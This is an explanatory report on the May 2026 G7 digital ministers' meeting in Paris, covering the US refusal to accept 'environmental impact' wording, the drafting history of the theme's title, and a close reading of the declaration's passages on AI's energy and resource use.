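# The G7 dispute over AI's energy and environmental impact, Paris, May 2026

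## What was the meeting, and what was in dispute?

The digital ministers of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, met in Paris on 29 May 2026 to agree on a joint text about digital technology and artificial intelligence. France chaired the group and wanted it to address the environmental impact of digital technology, including AI. The United States would not accept that framing. Boursorama's *IA, cybersécurité, mineurs* (2026) reported on the morning of the meeting that the French economy ministry had called the phrase "environmental impact" an American "red line". By evening all seven governments had adopted the G7 Ministerial Declaration on Digital & Technology. Its passage on the subject covers energy supply, electricity grids and the efficient use of resources, but does not use the words "environmental impact".

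Most of what the public knows about the American side comes from French officials, who also had to defend the result. Anne Le Hénanff, the French minister who chaired the meeting, told reporters that she had wanted Washington to recognise that the issue needed discussion, and that it had done so, according to CP24's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* (2026). Her account may well be accurate, but it is one party's description of a closed-door negotiation.

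### How the G7 works

The G7 members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The leaders of six of them first met in 1975 at Rambouillet, after the first oil crisis, and Canada joined a year later. The European Union takes part in the meetings but never chairs them because it is a bloc of 27 countries, not a single nation (Reuters explainer in Malay Mail, 2026).

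The G7 has no charter, no permanent staff and, according to the French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs' *France's action in the G7* (2025), no legal existence. Its work depends on the member country that holds the presidency for the calendar year. That country sets the agenda, drafts the texts, hosts and pays for the meetings, and decides which outsiders to invite. Canada held the presidency in 2025, and France took over on 1 January 2026. The United States follows in 2027, so any G7 work on AI and the environment that France started would pass to the government that had resisted it.

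A G7 presidency divides the year's work into tracks, each a series of meetings among officials that leads up to a meeting of ministers. The French Treasury's *France's G7 Presidency in 2026* lists seven: finance, trade, foreign affairs, development, home affairs, digital and environment. The environment track produced seven declarations, according to IDDRI (2026), a Paris institute that studies sustainable development, so France could evidently get the United States to accept some environmental texts that year. The dispute arose when France raised environmental issues in the digital track.

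The G7 has no voting rules or other written procedure, and its members usually decide by consensus, as the G7/G20 Documents Database's *About G7* explains. A declaration goes out in the name of every minister present ("We, the G7 Digital and Technology Ministers…"), so every government has to accept every sentence. A single country can therefore block a phrase by withholding its name.

That leaves the host with a few unattractive choices. It can soften the text until everyone signs. It can publish the stronger version in its own name as a chair's summary, which may include views that some participants do not share, unlike a communiqué, which all the leaders negotiate and accept (Warren and Koch, 2025, *G7/8 Documents by Type, 1975–2024*). Or the majority can record the disagreement in the communiqué, as it did in 2017, when President Trump would not commit to the Paris climate agreement and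 the other leaders singled out the United States. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Does the G7 Do?* calls that step unusual.

Boursorama reported that, until the last day, France kept open the option of publishing the document on sustainable digital technology under the presidency's name alone if some members would not sign it. In the end, all seven countries adopted a carefully worded joint declaration, and France published several papers on energy and resource efficiency alongside it. The ministers "note" these presidency papers in the declaration but do not adopt them.

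A ministerial declaration has no legal force, so no court or agency can hold a government to it. *G7 France*, a book on the Evian summit, counts 332 commitments on digital technology and AI in the history of G7 summits and classes them as "politically binding", which means roughly that a government will be embarrassed if it ignores them. Officials who draft later texts like to reuse sentences that everyone has already accepted, because those are safe. Diplomats call this agreed language, and it is a large part of why governments will spend months negotiating the wording of a document that doesn't legally bind them.

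The British Foreign Policy Group's *Practicalities and Principles of Consensus*, which uses climate policy as its example, argues that without binding agreements a body like the G7 will keep compromising its principles to hold on to its most powerful members. The Paris meeting fits that description fairly well, although the alternative was probably a French paper signed by fewer countries, not including the United States.

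### The road to Paris and Evian

The Direction générale des Entreprises' press kit, *Présidence française du G7 filière numérique* (2026), lists four working rounds among officials between 24 February and 27 May, with three online sessions in between. The ministers met on 29 May and had seventy minutes for each of four priorities, then ten minutes to adopt the declaration. Ten minutes is too short for negotiation, so officials must have done most of the bargaining in the earlier rounds.

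The four priorities were secure AI, the spread of AI through the economy, the resilience and resource efficiency of the digital sector, and the protection of minors online. The dispute was over the third, Priority 3. The wording of its title also varied. In the French press kit, the timetable describes the session as being about "resilience and sustainability", but elsewhere the priority is called "resilience and performance". The adopted text uses "resilience and resource efficiency".

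The meeting was also preparation for the annual summit of presidents and prime ministers, which draws on ministers' texts. France held the summit at Evian-les-Bains, on Lake Geneva, from 15 to 17 June 2026. Lescure, the French economy minister, and Le Hénanff wrote in the press kit that the digital meeting would enrich the work there.

Little of the digital ministers' work on Priority 3 reached the leaders' summit at Evian. The leaders issued nine texts, including one on a safer digital space for minors, but none of the titles listed in IISD's *G7 Recommits to Development Investment Finance to Drive Shared Prosperity* (2026) concerns the energy or resources that AI consumes. On AI more generally, the leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors to keep discussing opportunities and risks. According to Chatham House's *Macron’s Evian summit shows the limits Trump places on the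 G7* (2026), France built the summit agenda to avoid subjects on which the United States would not engage, including climate change. Two weeks earlier, the digital ministers had tried to negotiate a subject closely related to those France avoided.

### Who took part

The delegations, as the French press kit and the Japanese ministries list them, were these:

| Member | Delegates | Post |
|---|---|---|
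| France (chair) | Anne Le Hénanff | Minister delegate for AI and digital affairs |
| United States | Michael Kratsios | Director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy |
| United Kingdom | Liz Kendall | Secretary of state for science, innovation and technology |
| Germany | Karsten Wildberger | Federal minister for digital transformation and government modernisation |
| Italy | Adolfo Urso; Alessio Butti | Minister of enterprises; under-secretary for technological innovation |
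| Canada | Evan Solomon | Minister of AI and digital innovation |
| Japan | Horiuchi Noriko; Komori Takuo; Tomiyasu Taiichiro | State minister for internal affairs and communications; parliamentary vice-minister of economy, trade and industry; vice-minister for digital policy |
| European Union | Henna Virkkunen | Executive vice-president of the European Commission |

France also invited Brazil, India, Kenya, South Korea and Switzerland, along with the non-profit Open Source Initiative and the OECD, the Paris-based organisation of mostly rich countries that does much of the G7's technical work. The guests ranged from Kenya's minister for the digital economy to India's ambassador in Paris. They were scheduled to attend a working breakfast and a half-hour session after the declaration's adoption. Only the G7 members adopted the declaration.

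The Spanish news agency EFE reported, in Swissinfo's *El G7 fija como prioridad internacional la seguridad de los menores*, that the United States had sent the lowest-ranking delegation of the seven, but the list of delegates makes this doubtful. Japan sent three people, none of them a cabinet minister. The French list gives Horiuchi's title as "ministre d'Etat", which in France is an honour for the most senior members of a government, but a Japanese state minister is a minister's deputy. Six months earlier, her own ministry had translated her title as "Vice Minister" in Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of the G7 Industry, Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (2025). Posts in the American and Japanese systems are hard to compare, but Kratsios runs a White House office and advises the president directly, so he probably does not rank below all three Japanese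 delegates.

Sending Kratsios was normal for the United States and did not signal any objection. The same Japanese report lists him as the US representative at the previous ministerial, in Montreal in December 2025, where Britain sent only a minister of state. *Deputy U.S. Chief Technology Officer at the G7 ICT and Industry Ministerial* records him speaking as head of the American delegation in Turin in 2017, when he held the more junior post of deputy assistant to the president. According to EFE, Le Hénanff described him in Paris as "positive and constructive".

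### The technical terms

A data centre is a building full of computers that run online services, including AI. The computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so the building also needs cooling, which uses more electricity and often water.

AI uses data centres for training and inference. To train a model, a developer runs a very large number of specialised chips for weeks or months while the model adjusts to its data. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. Each request uses very little electricity compared with a training run, but requests arrive continuously, and their total electricity use grows with the number of users and the length of the tasks they give the model.

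Engineers measure the building's efficiency by its power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computers use. If the computers use 100 million kilowatt-hours in a year, and cooling, lighting and electrical losses take another 30 million, the PUE is 130 ÷ 100, or 1.3. A building with no overhead would have a PUE of 1.0.

The ratio is useful but easy to misread, because it can improve while total electricity use rises, and the reverse. If the operator doubles the computing to 200 million kilowatt-hours and improves the cooling so that the PUE falls to 1.2, the building uses 240 million kilowatt-hours, 85% more than before. If the operator instead installs more efficient chips that need only 80 million kilowatt-hours and the overhead stays at 30 million, the total drops to 110 million, but the PUE worsens to about 1.38. PUE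 measures the building's overhead relative to its computing. It doesn't measure how much electricity the site uses in total, how clean that electricity is, or whether the computing is useful.

Water usage effectiveness (WUE) measures the litres of water used for each kilowatt-hour of computing. At a WUE of 1.5, the first data centre above would use 150 million litres a year. WUE usually counts only water used at the site, not what power stations consume to generate the electricity. Improving PUE can worsen WUE, because cooling by evaporation tends to use less electricity but more water. An operator in a dry region may therefore have achieved an excellent PUE by using less power from the grid and more of the region's water.

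Both figures describe a building in operation. A life-cycle assessment adds up a product's impacts from mining and manufacture through use to disposal. France used this wider method. In the press kit, it put digital technology at about 4% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, rising to 7% by 2040, and attributed nearly 80% of the sector's footprint to the manufacture of equipment. Those numbers cover the whole digital sector, including people's own devices. Manufacture is likely to account for a much smaller share of AI's footprint, because AI servers work hard around the clock while a phone is idle most of the time. Still, if the French figure is roughly right for the sector as a whole, a policy that covers only electricity use misses most of the sector's footprint.

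Energy use is one part of environmental impact. France wanted the G7 to also count water, metals, electronic waste and pollution, over the whole life of the equipment and for all digital technology. A government can care about electricity for reasons unrelated to the environment, because power costs money and shortages delay construction. It can therefore sign a text on grids and efficiency without contradicting itself when it rejects the broader category of environmental impact and the idea that environmental policy should restrain AI's growth.

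## What did France propose, and what did the United States refuse?

### The programme of 3 February

Roland Lescure presented the year's digital programme in Paris on 3 February 2026, three weeks before officials held their first working meeting. The French G7 presidency's *Présidence française du G7 Filières finances et numérique* (2026) covers the environmental part of the programme in two sentences, under the heading "reconciling resilience and sustainability in the digital sector". France proposed that the G7 look for good practices and for ways to assess and reduce the impacts of fast-growing digital use, including generative AI. Its examples were the consumption of energy, water and metals, and the supply of low-carbon electricity to data centres. It also stressed the importance of coordinated strategies among G7 countries.

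Some parts of the proposal would demand far more of governments than others. Measuring how much water data centres use takes little effort and doesn't commit anyone to using less. Low-carbon electricity is harder because it affects which power stations a country builds and runs. Even an extremely efficient data centre can miss the goal if it runs on gas turbines. Coordinated strategies would tie each government's domestic policy to that of its partners.

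France set a vaguer goal for the environment than for other parts of the programme. It wanted agreed principles on children's online safety, followed by an action plan, and a common approach to open-source AI, but on the environment it promised only that work would begin. French officials may already have expected trouble. They presented the whole programme as a continuation of the AI summit that France hosted in February 2025, which they credited with a broad consensus. But France had failed to get the United States to join that summit's declaration, according to *Online child protection likely to find favour at digital G7* (2026), an AFP report in The Star.

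### The fuller list in the press kit

By 29 May France had a longer list of aims, which the Direction générale des Entreprises set out in the press kit for the ministers' meeting. The kit is the fullest public statement of what France wanted, but it was written for journalists. No draft that France put to the other delegations seems to be public.

Most of the list depends on a shared method for measuring the environmental impact of digital technology. Without one, some operators count the water that power stations consume and others leave it out, so comparing their figures is not very useful. France wanted common standards and more open data to make the numbers comparable across countries.

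France also wanted the method to be "multi-criteria" and to cover the whole life of the equipment. Suppose a company scraps its servers after three years instead of six and buys models that use a third less power. Its electricity use falls, so its impact also falls if only energy is counted. A multi-criteria count would add the metals in the new machines, the water used and pollution caused by making them, and the waste from the old ones, and the early replacement might look like a mistake. France's list also allowed for "other negative externalities", meaning costs that fall on people outside the transaction.

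France favoured longer-lasting devices, better energy and water performance in digital infrastructure, and more efficient AI models. It also asked the other members for examples of what they were doing at home, which it collected in the French G7 presidency's *Overview G7 practices resilience and resource efficiency* (2026). One of the British entries is about identifying which AI tasks could move from data centres to users' devices. This was a fairly safe request, since a government can describe what it already does without promising to do more.

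France also argued on economic grounds that if each country sets its own standards and reporting rules, a company that operates in several countries has to comply with a different set in each one. It saw the G7 as a place where large economies can bring their positions closer before they adopt incompatible laws. France added that cleaner digital technology would serve the industry's interests, and that people too often present it as a burden on competitiveness.

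This was probably the best argument to make to an American administration that dislikes regulatory costs. But a government with few environmental rules for data centres has little to harmonise, and it could reply that Europe might avoid the conflict by writing fewer rules. In the same press kit's chapter on AI safety, France wrote that the EU's AI law should now spread beyond Europe, so that nobody gains from looser regulation. An American official who read both chapters could reasonably have suspected that "avoiding fragmentation" meant adopting the European approach.

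After February, France asked its partners to measure more impacts but take less joint action. The press kit's chapter on Priority 3 adds electronic waste and pollution to the list of impacts. It does not mention low-carbon electricity for data centres, and it replaces coordinated strategies with a "space for discussion" where governments can compare practices and methods. The two documents do not show whether American pressure caused these changes, but the changes are in the direction one would expect after three months of resistance.

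### From February to May

Officials first met online on 24 and 25 February, then in Paris on 24 and 25 March. They held an online session on 15 April and a third full meeting in Paris on 22 and 23 April. Very little is known about what they said at these meetings.

The main clue to what the United States refused is what Le Hénanff said after the talks. Boursorama's *Protection des mineurs, IA et impact énergétique* (2026) quotes her as saying that the American acknowledgement she had secured "was not the case" at the start. Swissinfo reports her adding that France obtained it through persistent discussion. The subject had been in the published programme since February, so she probably meant that American negotiators would not at first acknowledge it in a joint text, not that they refused to discuss it.

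The April meeting overlapped with a gathering of G7 environment ministers, also in Paris, on 23 and 24 April. *France drops climate from G7 environment talks to appease Trump* (Le Gentil, Camut and Weise, 2026) reported that France had taken climate change off the environment ministers' agenda to prevent a rift with the United States, citing a French government official who said that Paris wanted "a message of unity". That same week, a different French ministry was still asking the Americans to sign a text on the footprint of computing. That footprint includes water use and electronic waste, which ministers can discuss without mentioning the climate. Still, the American negotiators in the digital talks had some reason to think that France would give way if they held out.

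Meetings became more frequent in May, with online sessions on 12–13 May and 20 May and a fourth full meeting in Paris on 26 and 27 May, before the ministers arrived. The delegations had missed a deadline the week before the Paris meeting. Four people familiar with the negotiations told Politico that the delegations were struggling to agree on the wording, according to a Romanian summary, Gândul's *SUA și Marea Britanie, în dezacord cu Franța privind protecția copiilor online*. The environment was not the only cause of the delay, as the report mainly concerns child protection, where a French official accused both the United States and Britain of trying to "dilute" the commitments.

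### What to call it

The name of the theme caused trouble of its own. Four versions are on record:

| Wording | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| "Environmental impact of digital technology" | The French finance ministry's description, in late May, of the title that the Americans rejected |
| "Resilience and sustainability" | The programme of 3 February; the press kit's timetable for 29 May |
| "Resilience and performance" | The press kit's chapter heading for Priority 3 |
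| "Resilience and resource efficiency" | The declaration adopted on 29 May |

The finance ministry said the American "red line" applied even to the theme's title, according to The Star, but it is not clear when the Americans drew it. The programme that France published in February already used "resilience and sustainability" rather than "environmental impact". *France says digital G7 priorities include security, AI uptake, children's safety* (Newman and Coin-Deleau, 2026), published the same day, used the phrase "sustainable technological development". Either the United States objected before the public launch, or French officials used "environmental impact" in the talks but never in the published programme.

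"Impact" was the most demanding of the four wordings because it implies that digital technology does some harm to nature and that someone should measure it. "Sustainability" is softer because, although it usually refers to the environment, it can also describe debt, and the French word, *durabilité*, can simply mean that something lasts. France kept this wording in public for most of the negotiation.

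AFP's *Digital G7 discusses online child protection* (2026), published on the day of the meeting, gave the theme's current name as "performance". The name drops explicit mention of the environment, but *performance énergétique* is the ordinary French term for energy efficiency, and the press kit uses "performance" in that sense when it discusses the energy and water that infrastructure consumes. A French official could therefore accept the word as a discreet reference to resource use, while an American official could take it to mean faster computing.

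The declaration's "resource efficiency" is clearer than that, and for France it is a small recovery, because it brings natural resources back into the title without suggesting damage. The phrase was probably in use before the ministers met, since the text of the press kit's chapter on Priority 3 also refers to strengthening "resilience and resource efficiency" in the digital sector. The kit's editors seem to have worked from drafts of different dates without making the headings match. On its web page for the G7 declaration, the British government shortened the topic further, to "digital resilience and efficiency", which leaves out resources.

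French officials kept using the phrase the United States had rejected. One of the four aims that open the press kit's chapter is to develop shared ways of measuring "the environmental impact of digital technology". The American refusal applied to what all seven governments would sign, so France could still write what it liked in its own name.

### The French briefing of 27 May

On the last day of the fourth working meeting, French officials told reporters that the United States would not commit, in a joint G7 agreement, to tackling the technology sector's environmental impact (Herrero, 2026, *US refuses to budge on environmental impact of tech, regulating Big Tech*). The officials said it was also unwilling to discuss regulating "industry players". The second refusal went beyond the environment, but it mattered for Priority 3 because most of what France wanted, such as open data and longer-lived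 devices, would require companies to act.

Le Hénanff told AFP the same day that the environment "may be where it's going to be most complicated". Her government was more hopeful about AI safety, child protection and the spread of AI among businesses. The finance ministry said the talks overall were "making good progress".

These briefings are useful evidence, but French officials had a reason to sound pessimistic, because if the press expected nothing on the environment, a single sentence about it in the declaration would look like a success. Pisonero Hernández reports in *G7 agrees to protect minors online* that two days later Le Hénanff called the American acknowledgement "a huge step", but conceded that France would have liked to go further on data centres.

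There is no comparable account from the other side. The White House official quoted in Politico's report on the overrunning talks spoke only about children, saying the administration thinks technology companies should protect them and give parents more control. Britain's technology department declined to comment. The only plainly critical comment came from an industry representative, who said, also in a discussion of child safety, that French "rigidity" was complicating the negotiations. A spokesman for the French digital ministry denied any tension and pointed out that France would hold the presidency until December, so it could try again for anything it failed to get now.

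German and British accounts add little about the dispute. Karsten Wildberger, the German minister, said as he arrived that the preliminary discussions had been "very good". The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *G7 nations agree first-ever joint approach to protecting children online* focuses on online safety, AI risks and help for small businesses, and gives little indication that the delegations had quarrelled over the environment.

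Jason Oxman, who heads the American trade association ITI, was in Paris on 28 May for a meeting of industry bodies from the G7 countries. ITI's members include Apple, Amazon, Google and Nvidia. Oxman told AFP that he hoped the governments would regulate only where it was "vital and necessary", according to Boursorama. His view fits the American refusal to discuss "industry players", although he was speaking for companies and not for the delegation. The industry bodies, meeting as the Tech7, gave the G7 seven recommendations. Alliancy's *Face au risque de fragmentation, la souveraineté se conjugue désormais* lists their subjects as cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, quantum technology, AI adoption, data flows, health systems and cooperation among democracies. The environment is not among them, so France had no visible support from industry either.

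The documents support the outline of the French account. The titles changed in a way that an American objection would explain, and the declaration avoids the phrase "environmental impact". It is much less certain that the United States was alone, since other governments may have been content to let Washington object. There is slight evidence that it was alone, because French officials named Britain alongside the United States when they complained about child protection, but named only the United States on the environment. If another member had openly taken the American side, they would probably have mentioned it.

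### The fallback

France had planned a main declaration with four annexes, one for each theme. If members could not agree on the document on sustainable digital technology, France would issue that one in the presidency's name alone. The English version of AFP's report mentions shared language for only three annexes, omitting the one on sustainability, which suggests that a joint text on that theme still looked doubtful.

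The arrangement would have limited the damage. The United States could have signed the declaration and the three other annexes, and France could have kept its references to environmental impact and the whole life of equipment in a separate document of its own. But no other government would have been answerable for that document, and the United States could have ignored it after taking over the G7 presidency in 2027. The arrangement was also a weak threat, because the United States had already stayed out of a French declaration on AI in February 2025 and was unlikely to worry about staying out of an annex.

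France did publish a summary in the presidency's name later in the year, on a different subject. It wanted a G7 group to test advanced AI models and share information about incidents, but the United States would not join the other six members in a statement. France published the summary after an online meeting of ministers on 20 October, according to UA.News' *US did not support France's initiative on advanced AI safety* (2026), which relays a Politico report. A White House representative, speaking anonymously, said the United States refused because the proposal was vague and threatened to create unnecessary bureaucracy. There seems to be no equivalent explanation for the objection to "environmental impact" in May.

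As the ministers gathered on 29 May, Lescure said that G7 members always agree on some things and agree less on others. AFP reported that he expected different views on "the challenge of using resources efficiently for AI". That wording was much closer to the title the ministers were about to adopt than to the one the Americans had rejected. Le Hénanff expected the discussions on sustainable technology to produce intentions more than "firm and definitive commitments". The Priority 3 session was due to start at 2 p.m., and its heading in the timetable still included the word "sustainability".

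## What does the declaration say about energy and resources?

The ministers gave Priority 3 three paragraphs, one of which is a single sentence about a French paper. They recognise that digital technology uses a growing amount of energy and natural resources. They commit to supplying AI with power but promise rather little about reducing what it uses.

### What the ministers recognise

The G7 ministers begin by saying that digital technologies "consume an increasing amount of natural resources and energy" and that this trend grows as new uses spread. This is the plainest admission in the text, and it covers the whole digital sector, including AI. Anyone can check it against statistics, but the ministers gave no figure, so it would be true whether consumption rose by 1% a year or doubled.

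The ministers say that if energy is unreliable or resource use is wasteful, digital technology becomes more exposed to shocks, natural disasters and shortages, AI grows more slowly, and the prices of natural resources may change. These are harms to the digital industry or to people who buy the same resources. The ministers mention natural disasters only as a danger to digital technology and don't consider whether its emissions might make some of them worse.

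One item on the list, "negative externalities", could mean environmental damage. France used the same phrase in its press kit, next to electronic waste and pollution. The declaration attributes these externalities to "shortcomings" in energy generation and resource use, whereas the G7 leaders wrote in June 2025, according to Science|Business, that AI adoption itself would produce them. The declaration does not define the phrase, so a French official who reads it as pollution and an American official who reads it as higher electricity bills for people living near a data centre can both sign.

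The ministers also present AI as part of the remedy, writing that it can make energy systems more efficient and help to save natural resources "in certain use cases". That qualifier suggests they did not mean to present AI as a net saver of resources.

The declaration describes energy supply and efficiency as "key" to building digital infrastructure and AI models. It calls for "reliable and diversified" generation and modern grids but names no energy source. In February, France had asked for low-carbon electricity for data centres. "Diversified" is much easier to agree on because it fits a mix of gas and coal as well as one of nuclear and wind.

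### What they promise

The three paragraphs use their firmest wording on energy supply, where the ministers say they are "committed to powering AI now and in the future". They give no quantity or date, so the commitment would be hard to break unless AI companies ran short of electricity. In the declaration's introduction, the ministers also commit to "ensuring the resilience and resource efficiency of the digital sector". That wording is just as firm, but it only summarizes the theme, and the paragraphs on Priority 3 set no target for it.

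The main promise about resources is weaker. The ministers will "strive to identify and support the scaling of solutions" that reduce negative externalities, benefit people and preserve natural resources, which commits them to an effort but not a result. Identifying solutions is also easy, and France's list of existing practices had arguably done so before the ministers met. Still, this is the only sentence in which the ministers treat natural resources as something to preserve, while the rest of the section treats them as something the industry consumes, pays for and manages.

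| What the ministers wrote | Type of statement | Could anyone check it later? |
|---|---|---|
| Digital technologies use more and more energy and natural resources | Recognition | Yes, with consumption statistics |
| AI will put growing pressure on grids "at current energy production levels" | Conditional forecast | Hardly, because production will change |
| Innovation should make energy systems more reliable and resilient "over time" | Forecast | No, because it has no date or measure |
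| They are committed to powering AI | Commitment | Only if supply clearly failed |
| They will "strive" to find and support solutions | Promise of effort | Barely, because almost any energy programme would count |
| Voluntary sharing of knowledge is important | Acknowledgement | Partly, by looking for anything governments share afterwards |

The knowledge sharing covers research, measurement and examples of use, and is meant to make AI models and hardware more efficient. The ministers want it to inform policymakers, "in close collaboration with scientific communities and the private sector". They do not ask companies to publish anything. They call the work an "initial effort", which suggests someone expected more to follow, but they set no date for a review.

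The easiest promise to check is in a French paper, not the declaration. The G7's *Overview of voluntary industry-led, academic, or multistakeholder initiatives* (2026) lists ways to measure the energy and resources that AI models need. France says in the introduction that new initiatives will go into the OECD's catalogue of AI tools. Anyone can check the catalogue in a year or two to see whether they were added.

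### A word search

A search of the whole declaration, including the parts on AI security, business and children, gives these results:

| Search term | Times used | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Water | 0 | |
| Climate | 0 | |
| Carbon | 0 | |
| Emissions | 0 | |
| Environmental (including "environmental impact") | 0 | |
| Data centre or data center | 0 | |
| Sustainable | 1 | "AI HUB for Sustainable Development", under Priority 1 |
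| Environment(s) | 2 | "Digital environments" and "enabling environment" |
| Impact(s) | 4 | Effects on people's lives, resource prices and children's self-esteem; the title of a French paper |
| Energy | 17 | 16 of them under Priority 3 |

The declaration also does not mention waste, pollution or metals. The word "sustainable" appears once, in the name of a programme that Italy launched during its G7 presidency to help African countries adopt AI, so it does not refer to the environmental footprint of computing.

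The ministers use the word "impact" about other things. They write in their opening paragraph that digital technology has a "profound impact on our lives", and in the part on minors that some online habits may "impact self-esteem". Under Priority 3 they use it for the prices of natural resources. According to French officials, the Americans objected to using the word about the environment, and the search results fit that account.

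Most surprisingly, the declaration does not contain the term "data centre". The term is neutral, and a government that wants to build more data centres has good reason to use it. The ministers instead write "digital infrastructure", which also covers cables and phone masts. Pisonero Hernández reports that the G7 recognised data centres' growing consumption of natural resources and energy. That is a fair guess at what the ministers had in mind, but they attributed the consumption to "digital technologies" in general.

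The term "natural resources" can include water and metals, so the declaration allows governments to work on either. But it doesn't require them to, and a government that reports only on electricity could say that it had followed the declaration. The declaration therefore neither names nor requires the "multi-criteria" method that France wanted.

### "At current energy production levels"

In the final paragraph, the ministers recognise that greater use of AI "will place growing pressure on our energy grids, at current energy production levels". The last five words attribute the pressure to countries producing too little energy, which makes producing more the obvious response. Without them, the sentence would attribute the pressure to AI, and a government could respond by building power stations, making AI more efficient or limiting how fast data centres connect.

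Suppose a region's power stations can supply 10 gigawatts, its peak demand is 9, and new data centres will need another 2. The region would be 1 gigawatt short at peak times. It could build more generation, or the data centres could use less power at those times. The qualifier draws attention to building more generation and away from reducing the data centres' peak use.

The sentence about pressure on grids is also slightly odd as engineering, because it attributes the pressure to production alone. A grid needs lines and transformers as well as power stations, and a shortage of lines can be just as serious. If the lines to the new site can carry only 1 gigawatt, the data centres will not get their 2 gigawatts however much the region produces. The ministers know this, since they mention "grid modernization" earlier in the section.

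The qualifier does not appear in the leaders' warning of June 2025, which otherwise has nearly the same wording. It is not publicly known who asked for it in 2026. The United States plausibly did, since the qualifier suits its position, but any government that wanted to build power stations could have proposed it.

Most readers of the news never saw the declaration's qualifier. AFP's English report, in CP24, quotes the ministers as acknowledging that AI "will place increasing pressure on electricity grids" and ends the quotation there, as does the French original in Boursorama. The British government's summary, in the notes to the press release from the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, refers to growing pressures on energy and infrastructure, also without the qualifier. These omissions make the G7 seem to have conceded more about AI's demand for power than it did.

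AFP also understated the declaration's scope by reporting that it covers AI's energy impact only as a matter of energy consumption. The declaration refers to natural resources too, and those references were a large part of what France managed to keep.

The sentence about the grid also says that AI's growth will have implications for "the resilience of the sector itself", without specifying which sector. The natural reading is the digital and AI sector, which the previous paragraph discusses, but the Japanese government's translation specifies the energy sector. That translation also renders the commitment to "powering" AI as a commitment to promote or advance it, so a Japanese reader would not learn that the ministers had promised electricity.

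### Two meanings of "durable"

The ministers twice call for energy that is "secure, reliable, durable, and affordable". In English, "durable" means long-lasting and is used more often of objects than of electricity. In French, *durable* is also the usual word for "sustainable", as in *développement durable*. Le Hénanff said after the meeting that there would be no "IA durable" without reliable energy and more efficient use of resources. AFP's English version gives the phrase as "sustainable AI".

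The difference matters for energy policy because a gas-fired power station with forty years of life and a secure fuel supply is durable in the English sense, but few people would call it environmentally sustainable.

Translations of the declaration already differ. Agence Europe's English version of an article Pisonero Hernández wrote in French quotes the ministers as wanting "safe, reliable, sustainable and affordable energy". A reader of that article would conclude that the United States had endorsed sustainable energy, although the official English text does not contain the phrase. The Japanese translation renders "durable" as "sustainable" the first time it appears and as "long-lasting" the second time, two paragraphs later.

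France can translate the sentence into French without changing the adjective "durable", and the French version will refer to sustainable energy. The negotiators may have chosen the word on purpose so that France and the United States could read it differently, as they could with "performance" in the title of the theme. But that is an inference about intent, and French officials drafted the text, so the word may simply be what a French speaker would use when writing in English. In June, G7 leaders also called for "diversified, resilient and durable supply chains" in a text on economic security, where "durable" makes sense as "long-lasting" and there was no need for ambiguity.

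### The stray brackets

The published declaration has two closing square brackets with no opening ones, both in the sentence where the ministers respond to the warning about grids. They expect innovation to improve the "reliability and resilience] of energy systems", and they stress the importance of investing in "secure, reliable, durable, and affordable] energy systems".

Negotiators put square brackets around wording that at least one delegation has not yet accepted. In a hypothetical draft that called for "[clean] [affordable] energy", both adjectives would still be under negotiation. As the delegations reach agreement, the chair deletes either the brackets alone or the words inside them too, so a finished text should have no brackets.

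The brackets appear both in the version hosted by a Japanese ministry and in the G7 (2026) copy at the University of Toronto, which credits the French economy ministry and was still uncorrected on 16 June. They are therefore not a copying error by the Japanese ministry, and probably come from the text that France circulated. The Japanese translation omits them.

Most likely, delegations were still negotiating all or part of this sentence at a late stage, and whoever cleaned up the draft missed two closing brackets. The second bracket comes right after the list of adjectives, so the delegations may have been arguing over what kind of energy to call for, perhaps including "durable". Without the opening brackets, readers can't tell where the disputed wording began or what the alternatives were.

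The brackets also don't identify who objected. It may have been the United States, but France had its own reasons to resist a sentence that presents innovation as the solution to the grid's problems. All seven governments accepted the whole text, so the brackets don't mean the wording was still in dispute when the ministers adopted it.

The two leftover brackets may be due more to haste than to conflict. Officials finished their last working meeting only two days before the ministers met. The introduction has a full stop followed by a comma after its mention of Priority 3, and the ministers call one document the "G7 Energy and AI Work Plan" in one paragraph and the "G7 AI and Energy work plan" in the next. In the G7 (2026) overview of practices, France dates its survey to March and April 2025, nine months before its presidency began, which is almost certainly a slip for 2026.

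### Whose papers are they?

The ministers treated the main products of the four priorities differently:

| Priority | Main product | The ministers' wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Secure AI | Talks on making AI risk assessments comparable | "We will initiate discussions" |
| 2. AI in the economy | A paper on what "open" AI means | "Our Vision" |
| 3. Resilience and resource efficiency | Lists of practices and of ways to measure AI's use of resources | "We note the French Presidency's efforts" |
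| 4. Minors online | A set of principles | "We support" |

In diplomatic drafting, to note a document is to acknowledge that it exists without approving or rejecting it. The wording here is slightly weaker than that, because the ministers note France's efforts on the papers rather than the papers themselves. A government could truthfully say that it had never expressed a view on their contents.

The papers differ in the same way. The G7 principles on minors and the G7 (2026) vision on openness are both in the ministers' voice. The principles open with "We, the G7 Digital and Technology Ministers, are committed", and the ministers present the vision as their own, although they call it a "non-binding reference". The two resource papers have "G7 French Presidency" at the top of every page. France calls the examples in the overview of practices "illustrative" and says they have "no prescriptive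 dimension".

Other governments' accounts match this. In the press kit, the Direction générale des Entreprises says that G7 members approved the openness paper, but describes the work on resources as a stocktaking by the presidency. The British press release says that countries agreed the principles and the vision. It mentions resources only in the notes, which say that ministers agreed to continue work.

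The contrast has exceptions. Under Priority 4, the ministers only "note the importance" of action by governments and online services to protect minors, and France alone will start discussions on a scientific initiative. Under Priority 3, the ministers themselves promise to power AI and to look for solutions. The contrast is sharpest in the supporting documents, which contain most of the detail.

Besides the two overviews, the ministers note two other papers. One is a policy paper by the French research institute Inria on agentic AI, meaning AI that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The other, from the OECD, is unfinished and covers how governments buy AI. The declaration describes the OECD paper as being about the "strategic role" of public procurement, but the linked file's name refers to guidelines for "efficient AI systems". The title may have lost its emphasis on efficiency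 during the talks, although a file name is weak evidence for that.

The overview of measurement initiatives has a stronger claim than the others to being a G7 document. Energy ministers had made identifying such initiatives part of the G7 (2025) work plan on energy and AI, which the United States accepted. The digital ministers acknowledged that the plan "requested" the overview, but they only noted the French work on it. The likely reason is its vocabulary, since the paper refers freely to carbon emissions, water use and environmental impact.

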